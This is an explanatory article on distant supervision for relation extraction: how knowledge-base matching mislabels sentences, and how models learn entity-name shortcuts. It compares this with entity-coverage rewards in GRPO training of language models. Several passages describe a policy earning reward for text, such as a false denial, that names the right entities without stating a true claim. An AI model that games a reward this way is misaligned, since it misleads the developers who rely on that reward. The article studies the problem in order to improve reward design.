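# What distant supervision research teaches about association-based reward signals

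## Relation extraction, reward signals and what they have in common

Relation extraction is the task of finding statements of the form "X stands in relation R to Y" in text and recording them as database entries. In reinforcement learning, as developers now apply it to language models, a model writes text, a scoring rule gives that text a number called a reward, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. The two fields have little history in common, but both require judging whether a piece of text states a fact, thousands or millions of times, and people are too slow and too expensive to make all of those judgments.

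In distant supervision, relation extraction researchers take a database of known facts, find sentences that name two entities the database relates, and label every such sentence as a statement of that relation. Some recent rewards for language models rely on a similar inference. They give credit for naming the right entities without checking what the text claims about them.

### Facts as triples

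A knowledge base, or knowledge graph, is a database that stores each fact as a triple consisting of a first entity, a relation and a second entity. Entities include people, places, organisations and events. For example, the triple (Arthur Schnitzler, born in, Vienna) records the birthplace of the Austrian writer Arthur Schnitzler. The order matters because the first entity is the person and the second is the birthplace.

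A relation extraction program that reads a sentence reporting Schnitzler's birth in Vienna should produce the triple (Schnitzler, born in, Vienna). *A systematic review of relation extraction task since the emergence of Transformers* (Ringwald, Gandon and colleagues, 2025) breaks this job into smaller tasks. The program has to spot the two names and work out which entity each refers to ("Paris" may be the French capital, a city in Texas or Paris Hilton). Then it has to decide whether the sentence relates the two entities at all, and by which relation. *A Survey of Deep Learning Methods for Relation Extraction* (Kumar, 2017) explains that a system can handle the last two decisions as one choice from a fixed list of relations plus a "no relation" option. A program that makes such a choice is called a classifier, and it learns from sentences already labeled with the right answer.

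Relation extraction was limited by a shortage of labelled examples. Human annotators produced clean data but worked slowly, so hand-made datasets stayed small. SemEval-2010 Task 8, for example, which Kumar describes, has 10,717 samples and nine relation types. Mintz, Bills and colleagues (2009), in *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data*, counted 16,771 relation instances in the hand-labelled corpora of the Automatic Content Extraction programme, against 116 million in Freebase, a free online database. They added that a classifier trained on one labelled corpus tends to be biased toward that corpus's kind of text. MacCartney and Potts, in notes for a Stanford course, say that a classifier needs at least tens of thousands of examples, and preferably hundreds of thousands or millions. They also point out that labelling those examples by hand is as slow and expensive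 as building the knowledge base by hand, which is the work the classifier should save.

Mintz and colleagues took the labels from Freebase instead. For the triple stating that Arthur Schnitzler was born in Vienna, distant supervision collects every sentence in a corpus that names both Schnitzler and Vienna. Researchers call this collection a bag, and the simplest version of the method labels every sentence in it as an example of "born in".

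### Policies, rollouts and advantages

In reinforcement learning, the learner is a policy. For language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines the policy as a probability distribution over possible completions of a prompt. The policy is the model itself, described by how likely it is to write each possible completion.

A rollout is one complete output drawn from that distribution. For a chatbot, that means a prompt and an answer. A search agent is a language model that can query a search engine and open web pages. In *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-grained Search Agent Supervision*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) count the agent's whole sequence of thoughts, tool calls and returned results, up to the final answer, as one rollout. The reward is a single number that usually applies to the whole response.

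A reward of 0.6 means little until one knows what else the policy might have scored on the same prompt. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, deals with this by comparison. The policy produces a group of *G* rollouts for one prompt, a reward function scores each of them, and the group's average serves as the baseline. Rollout *i*, with reward $r_i$, then has the advantage

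$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s + \epsilon}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward, $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose four rollouts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Ignoring ε, the successful rollout has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each of the others has −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training raises the probability of the successful rollout's text and lowers that of the others. The exact figures depend on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing the squared deviations by three instead of four gives advantages of +1.5 and −0.5. According to *OR Else* (2026), the quality of the estimate depends partly on this convention. Some variants of GRPO omit the standard deviation.

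Because advantages are relative, they are all zero when every rollout in a group earns the same reward, and the policy learns nothing from that group, whether the rollouts were all right or all wrong. With one reward per rollout, GRPO also gives every token (a word or piece of a word) the same advantage, so a correct sentence in a badly scored rollout becomes less likely along with the rest. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version that scores separate reasoning steps. The paper's full training objective limits how far a single update can move the policy and penalizes drift from a reference model.

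### Naming entities and stating facts

GRPO takes the rewards as given, so a great deal hangs on how the reward function computes them. Suppose the prompt asks for Schnitzler's birthplace, and consider three responses:

- The birth response: Arthur Schnitzler was born in Vienna.
- The story response: Arthur Schnitzler set a story in Vienna.
- The denial: Arthur Schnitzler was not born in Vienna.

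All three responses mention both entities, Schnitzler and Vienna, but only the birth response states that he was born there. The denial is false. The story response is true but doesn't say where he was born. Time Machine's *Viennese Schnitzler* records that he set most of his plays, novels and stories in the city.

An association-based reward is computed from words or entities that appear together, not from whether the claim made about them is true or supported. A simple form is entity coverage, the share of a reference list of entities that a rollout mentions. If the list contains Arthur Schnitzler and Vienna, all three responses reach full coverage. A response earns a verified-claim reward only if a claim it states passes a check against evidence or a trusted answer. If the claim being checked is that Schnitzler was born in Vienna, only the birth response earns the reward.

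Add a fourth response, "I could not find his birthplace", which names neither entity, and the advantage formula shows what each reward does to the group. The numbers are a constructed illustration:

| Response | Entity coverage | Advantage | Verified-claim reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Vienna | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Set a story in Vienna | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Not born in Vienna | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |
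| Could not find it | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −0.58 |

The entity coverage reward reinforces the denial exactly as much as the true answer and penalizes only the admission of ignorance. Without that admission, the reward has no effect on the group, because the three remaining scores are equal.

Real reward functions are less crude than this. Zhao and colleagues count an entity when its name appears as an exact string in the agent's thoughts, but they use the count only to give partial credit to rollouts with a wrong final answer. A correct final answer earns the full reward regardless of the count.

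Verified-claim rewards also differ from one another, mostly in which claim they check. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) breaks each question into short factual statements. A statement earns credit only if the response names the entities involved, the cited web pages support the statement about them, and the statement connects to the final answer through other supported statements. The story response would fail this test for a question about birth. It would earn the binary reward described in *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which equals 1 whenever a checker finds no contradiction between the response and the retrieved documents. The main term of the reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) is the number of claims a checker finds factual, divided by the total number of claims plus one. The birth response and the story response both score one half on that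 term, and only a separate term for relevance and general quality distinguishes them. A "verified" claim has therefore been checked, but the check may be wrong or the claim may not answer the prompt.

### Four ways to count mistakes

A labelling rule or reward function can treat a wrong item as right (a false positive) or a right item as wrong (a false negative). Identifying either error requires a standard outside the rule or function. For rewards, that standard is the oracle reward, the reward that a perfect check would give.

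*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) defines the two error rates as conditional probabilities. The false positive rate is the share of wrong items that get credit, and the false negative rate is the share of right items that get none. Precision and recall, which Ringwald and colleagues trace to MUC-4, a 1992 evaluation conference, are closely related. Recall is the share of right items that get credit, so it equals one minus the false negative rate. Precision is the share of credited items that are right.

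The false positive rate is the share of negative cases that a rule labels positive, which differs from one minus precision, the share of its positive labels that are wrong. For example, a labelling rule might be applied to 1,000 sentences that each name a person and a city, 100 of which state a birthplace. If the rule marks 90 of those 100 as birthplace statements, and also 90 of the other 900, its false positive rate is 90 / 900, or 10%. Its precision is 90 / 180, so half of its positive labels are wrong. If 500 of the 1,000 sentences stated a birthplace and the false positive and false negative rates both stayed at 10%, precision would rise to 90% even though the rule was no better.

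The three Schnitzler responses are an extreme case. Entity coverage credits all three, including the two that fail to state the fact, so its false positive rate is 100%, while one minus precision is only two thirds. The share of wrong labels among the sentences that distant supervision has marked is also one minus precision, so it is not comparable to a reward checker's false positive rate.

Errors can also be random or systematic. Gupta and Joshi call an error random if, given the item's true status, it is independent of the prompt and the response. An error is systematic if it varies with some feature of the response, such as a keyword or the answer's layout, so that a policy can learn to produce or avoid that feature. By this definition, the false positives of entity coverage are systematic, because they are triggered by names that a policy can include in its response.

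### Where the two mechanisms line up

The parts of distant supervision have rough counterparts in training with an association-based reward:

| Role | Distant supervision | Association-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Text under judgement | Sentence | Rollout |
| Stored knowledge | Knowledge-base triple | Reference entities |
| Automatic verdict | Label | Reward |
| Learner | Classifier | Policy |

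This correspondence is an inference from the definitions, not a finding of either field. It is weakest for the stored knowledge, because a triple names the relation that the labelling rule assumes the sentence to state, whereas a list of reference entities omits it. However, the list can come from a chain of triples with the relations removed. Zhang and colleagues train their search agents on questions generated by random walks through a knowledge graph, and Zhao and colleagues describe a similar procedure.

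Two differences could keep the lessons of one field from carrying over to the other. Journalists and encyclopedia editors wrote the sentences in a distant supervision corpus without knowing the labelling rule, and a bad label on a sentence about Schnitzler's stories doesn't change the sentence or produce more like it. A policy, however, writes its own training text. If entity coverage rewards the denial, denials become more likely in the next batch of rollouts, where the same rule scores them again. The share of false positives can therefore grow or shrink during training, whereas in a corpus it is fixed.

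The learners also have different objectives. Training adjusts a classifier until its predictions match the labels on fixed text. The classifier may learn a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label even when the property the label should record is absent. Held-out evaluation uses data kept out of training but labelled by the same automatic rule, so a classifier that relies on the shortcut can still score well. But it cannot change the sentences to get more favourable labels. By contrast, training moves a policy toward whatever text scores well, so a policy's shortcut is a way of writing. That could make systematic errors much more harmful than they were in relation extraction. The reward could also help, because a search agent often has to find the right entities before it can answer correctly, and a reward for naming them may teach it to search better even though nobody checked its claims.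 Which of these happens depends on how often the policy's claims are correct when it names the right entities, and only training experiments can measure that.

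## How co-occurrence labels are made and how often they are wrong

*Distant Supervision for Relation Extraction with an Incomplete Knowledge Base* (Min, Grishman and colleagues, 2013) credits the idea of distant supervision to Mark Craven and Johan Kumlien, who in 1999 used the Yeast Protein Database to label abstracts of biomedical papers. Ten years later, Mintz and colleagues used a general database to label text from an encyclopedia, and much of the later research on wrong labels starts from their system.

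### From Freebase to a classifier

Freebase collected its facts from Wikipedia infoboxes (the data tables beside articles), specialist databases of music and biography, US financial regulators' company data and its own users. Mintz and colleagues took a copy from July 2008, removed nameless entries, merged inverse relations such as book–author and author–book, and kept only the largest relations. This left 1.8 million triples covering 102 relations and 940,000 entities. Nationality was the largest relation, with 281,107 triples. "Contains", which links a place to a smaller place inside it, had 253,223, and place of birth had 105,799.

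Their text came from Wikipedia, with 800,000 articles for training and another 400,000 for testing. Encyclopedia sentences tend to state facts that a newspaper would leave out. Much of Freebase also came from Wikipedia, so its triples had a good chance of appearing in the text.

The system first ran a named entity tagger, a program that marks whether each word belongs to the name of a person, place, organisation or something else. It then joined neighbouring words with the same tag into one name, so "Edwin" and "Hubble" became "Edwin Hubble". Finally, it matched sentences to triples, so any training sentence that named both Hubble and his birthplace, Marshfield, counted as evidence for "born in".

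The classifier receives only a set of features from each sentence. For "Astronomer Edwin Hubble was born in Marshfield, Missouri", one feature records a person's name followed by "was born in" and a place name. Other features add a word or two on either side, or follow the grammatical path from one name to the other, which skips over any clauses in between. A feature matches another sentence only if every part matches exactly. This makes most features rare, but with this much text the useful ones still recur.

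Next, the system pools features by entity pair. If a pair appears in ten sentences and each yields three features, the classifier receives one example with thirty features. Pooling helps when no single sentence is enough to identify the relation. Mintz and colleagues give the example of Steven Spielberg and *Saving Private Ryan*. One sentence identifies it as Spielberg's film, but he might only have written or produced it. Another shows that he directed it but not that it is a film, and people also direct agencies and companies. Together, the two sentences suggest that he directed the film.

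A classifier also needs examples of unrelated entity pairs, but Freebase records only relations that hold. Mintz and colleagues therefore randomly sampled 1% of the entity pairs that appear in no Freebase relation and labelled them "unrelated".

The classifier is a multi-class logistic regression. For a pair with features $x$, it gives relation $r$ the probability

$$P(r \mid x) = \frac{\exp(w_r \cdot x)}{\sum_{r'} \exp(w_{r'} \cdot x)}$$

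where $w_r$ holds one weight per feature for relation $r$, and the sum runs over all the relations plus "unrelated". A feature with a large weight for "born in" pushes a pair towards that label. Training looks for the weights that make the automatic labels most probable, with a penalty on large weights.

The system, trained on labels nobody had checked, extracted candidate facts from the test articles and ranked them by confidence. Facts missing from Freebase could not be checked against it, so paid raters on Amazon's Mechanical Turk judged samples of the new triples. Mintz and colleagues report 10,000 new triples at a precision of 67.6%, or roughly 6,760 true facts that Freebase did not have.

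A bad label does little harm if its features never come up again. Freebase relates France to Nantes by "contains", so the sentence "Henry's Edict of Nantes helped the Protestants of France" becomes a training example for that relation, although it doesn't express it. "Richmond, the capital of Virginia" also becomes a training example. Mintz and colleagues note that the Richmond features would help with a new sentence such as "Vienna, the capital of Austria", and that the Nantes features would be less useful. This is probably because hardly any other sentence is worded like the Nantes one. By the same reasoning, a wrong pattern that recurs across many pairs should do much more harm.

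The 67.6% is also an average over relations with very different precision. For each of the ten relations that the system predicted most often, raters judged a sample of 100 from the 1,000 most confident predictions. Precision was 91% for place of birth, 84% for contains, 63% for nationality, 46% for film directors and 42% for county seats. Mintz and colleagues describe the director and writer relations as particularly ambiguous, because a sentence can link a person to a film without making the person's role clear.

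### Sentences that name both entities and state something else

Mintz and colleagues worded their assumption cautiously: a sentence that names two related entities *might* express the relation. Their training procedure has no room for the "might", since it credits every matched sentence to the relation. Riedel, Yao and McCallum (2010), in *Modeling Relations and Their Mentions without Labeled Text*, checked how often that goes wrong. They took three frequent relations and two corpora, drew 100 matched sentences for each relation from each corpus, and judged whether each sentence expressed the relation. The table gives the share that did not:

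| Corpus | Contains | Place of birth | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| New York Times | 20% | 35% | 38% |

The share of wrong labels (one minus precision) averages 31% for the New York Times. For Wikipedia, Riedel and colleagues give an average of about 13% in their text, but the three figures in their table average just under 17%. By either figure, the New York Times labels were wrong about twice as often as the Wikipedia labels.

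Each figure is based on 100 sentences, so the 38% could easily be off by ten points in either direction. That sample is too small to show a difference between nationality and place of birth. The gaps between nationality and "contains" in the newspaper, and between the two corpora for nationality, are too large to attribute to chance.

Riedel and colleagues attribute the nationality figure to what reporters write about. Citizens mostly live and take part in events in their own country, so a report of an event names the person and the country together. The reporter has no need to add that the person is a citizen, because readers want to know about the event. A Wikipedia article about a person normally does state their citizenship, and few of its other sentences mention the country unless the person held a special role such as a political office.

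The choice of corpus only partly explains how often labels are wrong. In *Multi-instance Multi-label Learning for Relation Extraction*, Surdeanu, Tibshirani and colleagues (2012) matched facts from Wikipedia infoboxes to a mixture of Wikipedia, news, blogs and telephone transcripts, and analysed more than 2,000 of the matches. The text did not express the relation in 39% of matches whose first entity was an organisation and 36% of those whose first entity was a person. Both rates are above the New York Times average in the earlier audit, even though this corpus included all of English Wikipedia. However, the relations were also different, and more than half of those in the evaluation data concerned alternative names, employment or membership.

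Another kind of error occurs when two entities have more than one relation. Surdeanu and colleagues give the example of Barack Obama and the United States, which a database could list under both "born in" and "employed by". The simplest labelling rule gives both labels to every sentence that mentions the pair, so a sentence about Obama's birth is also labelled "employed by". A sentence about his run for the United States Senate gets both labels although it states neither relation. In the training part of Riedel and colleagues' corpus, 7.5% of entity pairs had more than one label.

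Whether a label is wrong can depend on the relation being labelled. *Modeling Missing Data in Distant Supervision for Information Extraction* (Ritter, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2013) quotes a news sentence about an organisation that "has its Louisiana office in Baton Rouge". Baton Rouge is the capital of Louisiana, but the sentence doesn't say so, so a "state capital" label is wrong. A "contains" label would be fair, since an office in Baton Rouge can only be a Louisiana office if the city is in the state. For the capital relation, Ritter and colleagues found too little overlap between Freebase and the newspaper for a system to learn anything useful.

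### How a plausible pattern gains weight

Riedel and colleagues found a recurring wrong pattern in the "founded" relation. Roger McNamee founded the investment firm Elevation Partners, and this fact appears in some news sentences. But a 2007 New York Times article called him "a managing director at Elevation Partners". Distant supervision wrongly labels that sentence as a statement of founding because McNamee and Elevation Partners are a pair in the founder relation.

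McNamee did found the company, but the sentence does not state that he did. From many such sentences, the classifier learns a fact about companies, that managing directors are often founders, when it was supposed to learn how English sentences report that someone founded something.

Keeping only a sample of the unrelated pairs can make a classifier overconfident, as a constructed example shows. Suppose the training data contains 1,000 founder pairs and 10,000 unrelated pairs, and the phrase "a managing director at" occurs with 100 of the founder pairs and 10 of the unrelated ones. A classifier that used only this phrase would give any managing director a 100 in 110 chance, or 91%, of being the founder. If the 10,000 unrelated pairs were a one-in-ten sample, about the proportion Riedel and colleagues generally kept, the full corpus would contain about 100 unrelated pairs with the phrase, and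 the true chance would be about one half.

Riedel and colleagues trained a standard distant supervision system on the New York Times and asked two annotators to judge its top 1,000 predictions across all relations. Precision was 87%, but it was 45% among the top 100 predictions of "founded". Most of the founder errors came from patterns such as "director of", which the system weighted heavily because they appeared so often with founders in the training text. The team's replacement assumption, that at least one sentence per entity pair states the relation, reduced but did not eliminate these errors.

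The names here appear together for a reason that holds across hundreds of companies, not because of an accident in one sentence, as in the Nantes case. More training text would only make the pattern look more reliable. This is a systematic error by the definition in the previous section, because it depends on a phrase in the text.

### True statements labelled as negative

A false negative arises when a sentence states a fact that the knowledge base lacks, so the sentence matches no triple and is labeled negative. In an example from Ritter and colleagues, the database lists Bibb Latané as an employee of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, so a sentence calling him a professor there becomes a positive example of employment. The database has no entry for John P. McNamara, so a sentence calling him a professor at Washington State University becomes a negative example. The words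 "a professor at" then appear in the training data with opposite labels.

Gaps like this are common in Freebase. Min and colleagues found that 78.5% of the people in it had no nationality listed, 92.3% had no employment history, 93.8% had no place of birth and 98.8% had no parents, although everyone has parents and a birthplace.

To see what this does to labels, Min and colleagues sampled 200 unlabelled bags (those whose entity pair Freebase does not relate) from each of two datasets and read every sentence in them. They found a statement of one of the target relations in 8.5% of the sampled bags from the New York Times corpus of Riedel and colleagues, and in 11.5% of those from the mixed corpus of Surdeanu and colleagues.

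Those modest rates still produce many false negatives because unlabelled bags far outnumber positive ones. The New York Times dataset has 134 unlabelled bags for every positive one, so an error rate of 8.5% means about 11 false negatives per positive bag. In the other dataset there are about four. Even if every positive bag in the New York Times data stated its relation, the labels would capture only about one in twelve of the pairs whose relation the text states. The estimate is rough because it rests on 17 false negatives in a sample of 200 bags, but the labels would still miss most of these pairs if the true rate were half or double 8.5%.

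Xu, Hoffmann and colleagues (2013), in *Filling Knowledge Base Gaps for Distant Supervision of Relation Extraction*, measured both kinds of error on the same sentences. They sampled 1,834 sentences from the New York Times of 2006, each naming two entities, and judged whether each stated any of 50 common Freebase relations. They report that 133 did, that Freebase covered 32 of those, and that wrong matches made up a further 2.7% of the sample. The rest of this table follows by arithmetic:

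| | Freebase match | No match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a relation | 32 | 101 | 133 |
| States none | about 50 | about 1,651 | 1,701 |
| Total | about 82 | about 1,752 | 1,834 |

The labels can look nearly perfect or nearly worthless, depending on which error rate is reported. The false negative rate is 76% (101 in 133), while the false positive rate is only about 3% (50 in 1,701). But most sentences state none of the relations, so the 50 false positives outnumber the 32 correct matches, and about 61% of the positive labels are wrong. That is about twice the share Riedel and colleagues found in the same newspaper. The two figures need not conflict, because theirs comes from 300 sentences on three frequent relations, and the 61% comes from only about 82 matched sentences spread over 50 relations.

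Knowledge bases have gaps even in relations they cover well. Freebase listed more than 100,000 pairs of employers and employees, but Xu and colleagues found that 6 of 27 sentences calling a person an executive of an organisation stated a fact missing from Freebase. A system that matches names within single sentences will also miss statements that use a pronoun in place of a name. *Distant Supervision from Knowledge Graphs*, by Smirnova, Audiffren and Cudré-Mauroux, gives the example of a passage that names Elon Musk in one sentence and in the next says only that "he" is a cofounder of Tesla Motors.

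Mintz and colleagues expected that some of their "unrelated" pairs would in fact be related, but thought the effect on the classifier would be small on average. Later experiments suggest that it can be large. The clearest evidence comes from DocRED, a collection of 5,053 Wikipedia documents with human-checked labels. An average document has about 38,000 possible triples, too many for people to consider, so a distant supervision system and a trained model suggested about 28 per document. Annotators then read the document and discarded the wrong ones, leaving about 12.5. The project also released 101,873 documents without this check, in which distant supervision alone supplied 881,298 facts, according to *DocRED* (2019).

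The human check removed false positives, but it could do little about true facts that nobody had suggested. *Revisiting DocRED* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) re-examined 4,053 of the documents, using newer models to propose more triples. Two annotators checked each proposal, and a third settled disagreements. For example, Max Martin and Shellback produced Taylor Swift's song "I Knew You Were Trouble", but the original labels for a document about the song gave only Martin as producer because the knowledge base did not have Shellback. In the evaluation documents, the average number of triples per document rose from 12.3 to 34.7, so about 64.6% of the revised total had been missing. Of the 22.4 triples added per document, 6.7 came from logical rules, such as the rule that if A is a sibling of B, then B is a sibling of A.

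Tan and colleagues then trained one model design on the old labels and again on the new ones, and tested both versions against the new labels:

| Training labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.1% | 32.1% |
| Revised | 89.8% | 69.4% |

The model trained on incomplete labels rarely predicted a false relation, but it missed two thirds of the facts because its training data contained so many false negatives, true statements labeled "no relation". The system of Riedel and colleagues had the opposite problem, because false positives in its training data led it to predict too many relations.

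Mintz and colleagues' original design has some merit because it used only 1% of the unrelated pairs. Sampling leaves the proportion of wrong negatives unchanged but reduces their number relative to the positives. When Tan and colleagues trained on the original labels with only 10% of the negatives, recall rose from 32% to 52%, while precision fell from 92% to 78%. The expectation that wrong negatives would have a small effect may therefore have been less wrong for a heavily sampled training set than for one that keeps every negative.

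Facts are also more likely to be missing for lesser-known entities. Ritter and colleagues note that Freebase covers Barack Obama well but would be much more likely to lack facts about Donald Parry, a rugby league player of the 1980s. People in the news are better known than most people in Freebase, which may be why Ritter and colleagues described birthplaces as fairly well covered in their New York Times data, while Min and colleagues found 93.8% of them missing across Freebase. In *Does Recommend-Revise Produce Reliable Annotations?*, Huang, Hao and colleagues (2022) relabelled a subset of DocRED documents from scratch and found that the original labels favoured popular entities and relations. Models trained on those labels had the same bias.

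### What to expect from rewards

None of these studies tested a reward, so anything they imply about association-based rewards is a prediction. The main prediction is that a reward for naming entities will be wrong much more often for some questions than for others, depending on why the entities tend to appear together. A response that names a city and its state will usually have their relation right, but one that names a person and a company could describe the person as a founder, director, investor or critic, and would earn the same reward in each case.

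Suppose 10% of the rewarded responses to "contains" questions are wrong, and 55% of those to "founded" questions. These error rates come from the Wikipedia audit and the top founder predictions, and are used here only as an illustration. If 90% of rewarded responses concern "contains", the average error rate is 14.5%. If the two kinds are equally common, it is 32.5%, even though the reward function is the same. A developer who measured the first figure and then trained on a different set of questions would know very little about the errors in the new training run.

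The missing facts also suggest that entity coverage will produce false negatives. A reference list taken from a knowledge graph can leave out entities that would also support a correct answer, as the DocRED labels left out Shellback. Entity coverage would then be too low for a rollout that reached the right answer by an unlisted route. If the gaps follow the pattern in Freebase, this should happen more often with obscure subjects than with famous ones. The effect would be weaker where the question was generated from the graph, since the list must then include at least one route to the answer.

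Someone could check both predictions before training by reading a sample of scored rollouts, sorting them by relation and by why the entities appear together, and counting the errors in each group. The samples would need to be larger than those in the relation extraction audits, which used 100 sentences per group, too few to distinguish a 35% error rate from a 38% one.

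## What models learned from wrong labels, and why standard tests missed it

Relation extraction researchers usually tested their models by held-out evaluation, in which a model could repeat mistakes it had learned from the labelling rule and still score well. Mintz and colleagues had also paid people to judge a sample of predictions, but *Manual Evaluation Matters* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2021) reports that most later studies skipped that step. Gao, Han and colleagues built a large human-labelled test set to find out what the automatically labelled one had missed.

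### Relabelling the test sentences

Gao and colleagues worked with NYT10, a New York Times corpus that Riedel and colleagues had released in 2010 and that had since become the most popular dataset in the field. They removed duplicate sentences and cut the relations from 53 to 25, mostly by merging near-duplicate relations and dropping those that occurred in only the training set or only the test set.

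They then took every test sentence with a positive automatic label. To find facts the automatic labels had missed, they also trained a model to score the sentences labelled as stating no relation, and added the 5,000 with the highest scores. Four annotators read each sentence and decided which of the 25 relations it stated, if any, without seeing the automatic label or the model's prediction. A relation counted when more than half of the annotators chose it. When the votes were too scattered, the researchers chose the label.

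The finished set has 9,744 sentences, 5,174 entity pairs and 3,899 facts. A fact here is an entity pair with a relation that at least one sentence states. Measured against this set, the automatic labels had a precision of 69.1% and a recall of 33.9%. These rates work out to about 1,320 correct facts, 590 wrong ones and 2,580 missing ones. The labels were right for only 47.1% of entity pairs.

These rates come from sentences with positive labels and sentences that a model scored highly, so they don't describe the whole corpus. Most of the unread sentences probably state no relation, as labelled, so accuracy over all pairs would be well above 47.1%. Recall would be lower if anything, since the unread sentences could only add to the missing facts. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Active Testing*, drew a random sample of 400 entity pairs from the NYT10 test set and found that the automatic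 labels had wrongly marked 35 (8.75%) as unrelated. Min and colleagues had found almost the same rate in unlabelled bags from this corpus.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Accurate and Consistent Evaluation*, had asked a narrower question for a dataset they called NYT-H: does a sentence state the relation that its automatic label gives it? Two annotators answered for each of 9,955 sentences, and a third settled disagreements. The answer was yes for 5,202 sentences, or 52%. One reason this is lower than 69.1% is that Gao and colleagues counted a fact as correct if any sentence in the bag stated it. The share also varied enormously between relations:

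| Automatic label | Sentences | Sentences that state it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's company | 591 | 468 | 79% |
| Nationality | 1,128 | 731 | 65% |
| Contains | 4,475 | 2,754 | 62% |
| Company founder | 149 | 70 | 47% |
| Place of birth | 383 | 34 | 9% |
| Capital of a US state | 50 | 3 | 6% |

The birthplace figure is hard to reconcile with the 2010 audit, which counted only 35% of such labels as wrong in the same newspaper. The gap is too wide to be due to chance. The two teams may have sampled different parts of the corpus or used different criteria for when a sentence states a birthplace.

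### True facts that the sentence does not state

Gao and colleagues trained a range of models on the automatic labels and compared them on the human-labelled sentences. The most capable was BERT, a language model that Google had already trained to fill in missing words in a large body of text. BERT had the best overall scores, but its most confident predictions were wrong more often than those of an older and smaller network. The researchers read these errors and found that most were facts that the knowledge base listed but the text did not support. For example, when given a sentence saying that Arthur Schnitzler wrote a story set in Vienna, BERT predicted that he was born there.

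Schnitzler was born in Vienna, so a fact-checker would pass the prediction. It is still an error in relation extraction, because the task is to identify what the text states. A model that answers from the names is no use for finding facts that a knowledge base lacks.

The labelling rule encourages this because the label depends only on the pair of entities. A model that memorized every pair could match every automatic label without using the rest of the sentence, and it needs the other words only for pairs it hasn't memorized. Gao and colleagues suggest two sources for BERT's mistakes: facts it learned before it was trained on any relation labels, and cues it learned from the entities during that training. Their experiments don't separate the two.

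Gao and colleagues found signs of another shortcut while tidying the list of relations. NYT10 had 12 separate relations for regional capitals, including one each for US states, Chinese provinces and Italian regions. Scores fell slightly when these were merged, even though there were fewer classes to confuse. The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC), which is high when a system stays precise as it makes more predictions. For two versions of a convolutional network, AUC dropped from 31.8 to 28.4 and from 33.6 to 32.2. Gao and colleagues suspect that the models had been predicting the state-capital relation whenever the first entity was a US state, regardless of the rest of the sentence. Merging the relations removed that cue.

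This is a guess from a small drop in scores, but the counts from NYT-H make it plausible. Its training set has 684 sentences labelled with the state-capital relation, from just eight entity pairs. If the test sentences are typical, only about 6% of those training sentences state that a city is a capital. A model would learn eight pairs of names, or the fact that one of the entities is a state, much more easily than the wording of so few sentences.

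To see how much the names mattered, Gao and colleagues trained and tested a version of BERT with a placeholder in place of each entity name. This masked version was more precise than ordinary BERT among its top predictions, so the names caused some of ordinary BERT's confident errors. Further down the ranking, the masked version fell behind because ordinary BERT could use the names to extract more facts.

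### How much a model can do with names alone

Gao and colleagues took the idea of masking from an earlier set of experiments by Peng, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Context or Names?*. These used TACRED, a hand-labelled dataset of 106,264 examples and 42 relations, so the labels did not depend on a knowledge base. The researchers trained each model several times and varied what it could see. The scores are micro F1, which combines precision and recall over all predictions into a number between 0 and 1:

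| Input | Convolutional network | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence with names | 0.547 | 0.683 |
| Sentence with each name replaced by its type | 0.591 | 0.686 |
| Sentence with names masked | 0.441 | 0.570 |
| Names only | 0.434 | 0.466 |
| Types only | 0.295 | 0.277 |

Given only two names, BERT reached about two thirds of its full score. It usually used names mostly to identify the type of entity, such as person or date, since replacing the names with their types did not lower its score. On another dataset, Wiki80, BERT chose the right one of 80 relations 78% of the time from names alone, 81% from the sentence with names masked, and 91% from both together. *More Data, More Relations, More Context and More Openness*, a 2020 review of relation extraction, reports that names alone sometimes beat the masked text.

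Peng and colleagues then looked at examples that BERT got right with names and wrong without them. In 42% of these, the sentence stated the relation clearly, for instance by calling one company a unit of another, but BERT still got it wrong without the names, which suggests it had been relying on them. In 31%, even a person could not have identified the relation without the names. In the other 27%, masking had made the sentence ambiguous, for example by hiding whether a place was a country or a province. Masking therefore removes some legitimate evidence along with the shortcut.

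*Beyond the Numbers* (2024) cites a re-examination in which more than half of the challenging "no relation" examples in TACRED's development and test sets turned out to be mislabelled. These errors make the absolute scores less reliable, but they should matter less for the comparison between inputs, because every version of a model was tested against the same labels.

The convolutional network, the weaker model, did about as well with names alone as with masked text, so the results do not show that stronger models always rely more on names. It also improved when types replaced the names, as if the names had been misleading it. Peng and colleagues put this down to its limited ability to use context. The amount of training data mattered too. When trained on 1% of the TACRED examples, BERT scored higher from names (0.220) than from masked text (0.167), but when trained on all of them, it scored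 higher from masked text (0.570) than from names (0.466).

They also used distant supervision without teaching the model to memorise pairs of names. They matched Wikipedia sentences to Wikidata, another free knowledge base, and trained BERT to represent sentences with the same relation in similar ways, masking each name with a probability of 70%. Many of the matches must have been wrong. Yet when they trained the model on 1% of TACRED, it scored 0.485, compared with 0.211 without this pretraining. With the full dataset, the score rose only from 0.683 to 0.695.

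### Entity bias in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies still find that models depend on names, but their estimates of how much differ. He, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Relation Extraction*, replaced the names in TACRED's test sentences with others of the same type. The F1 score of LUKE, a relative of BERT with special representations for entities, fell from 70.8 to 44.4. Mensah, Kochkina and colleagues (2025), in *A Variational Approach for Mitigating Entity Bias in Relation Extraction*, ran a similar test on a large version of LUKE, and its F1 fell from 71.1 to 63.8.

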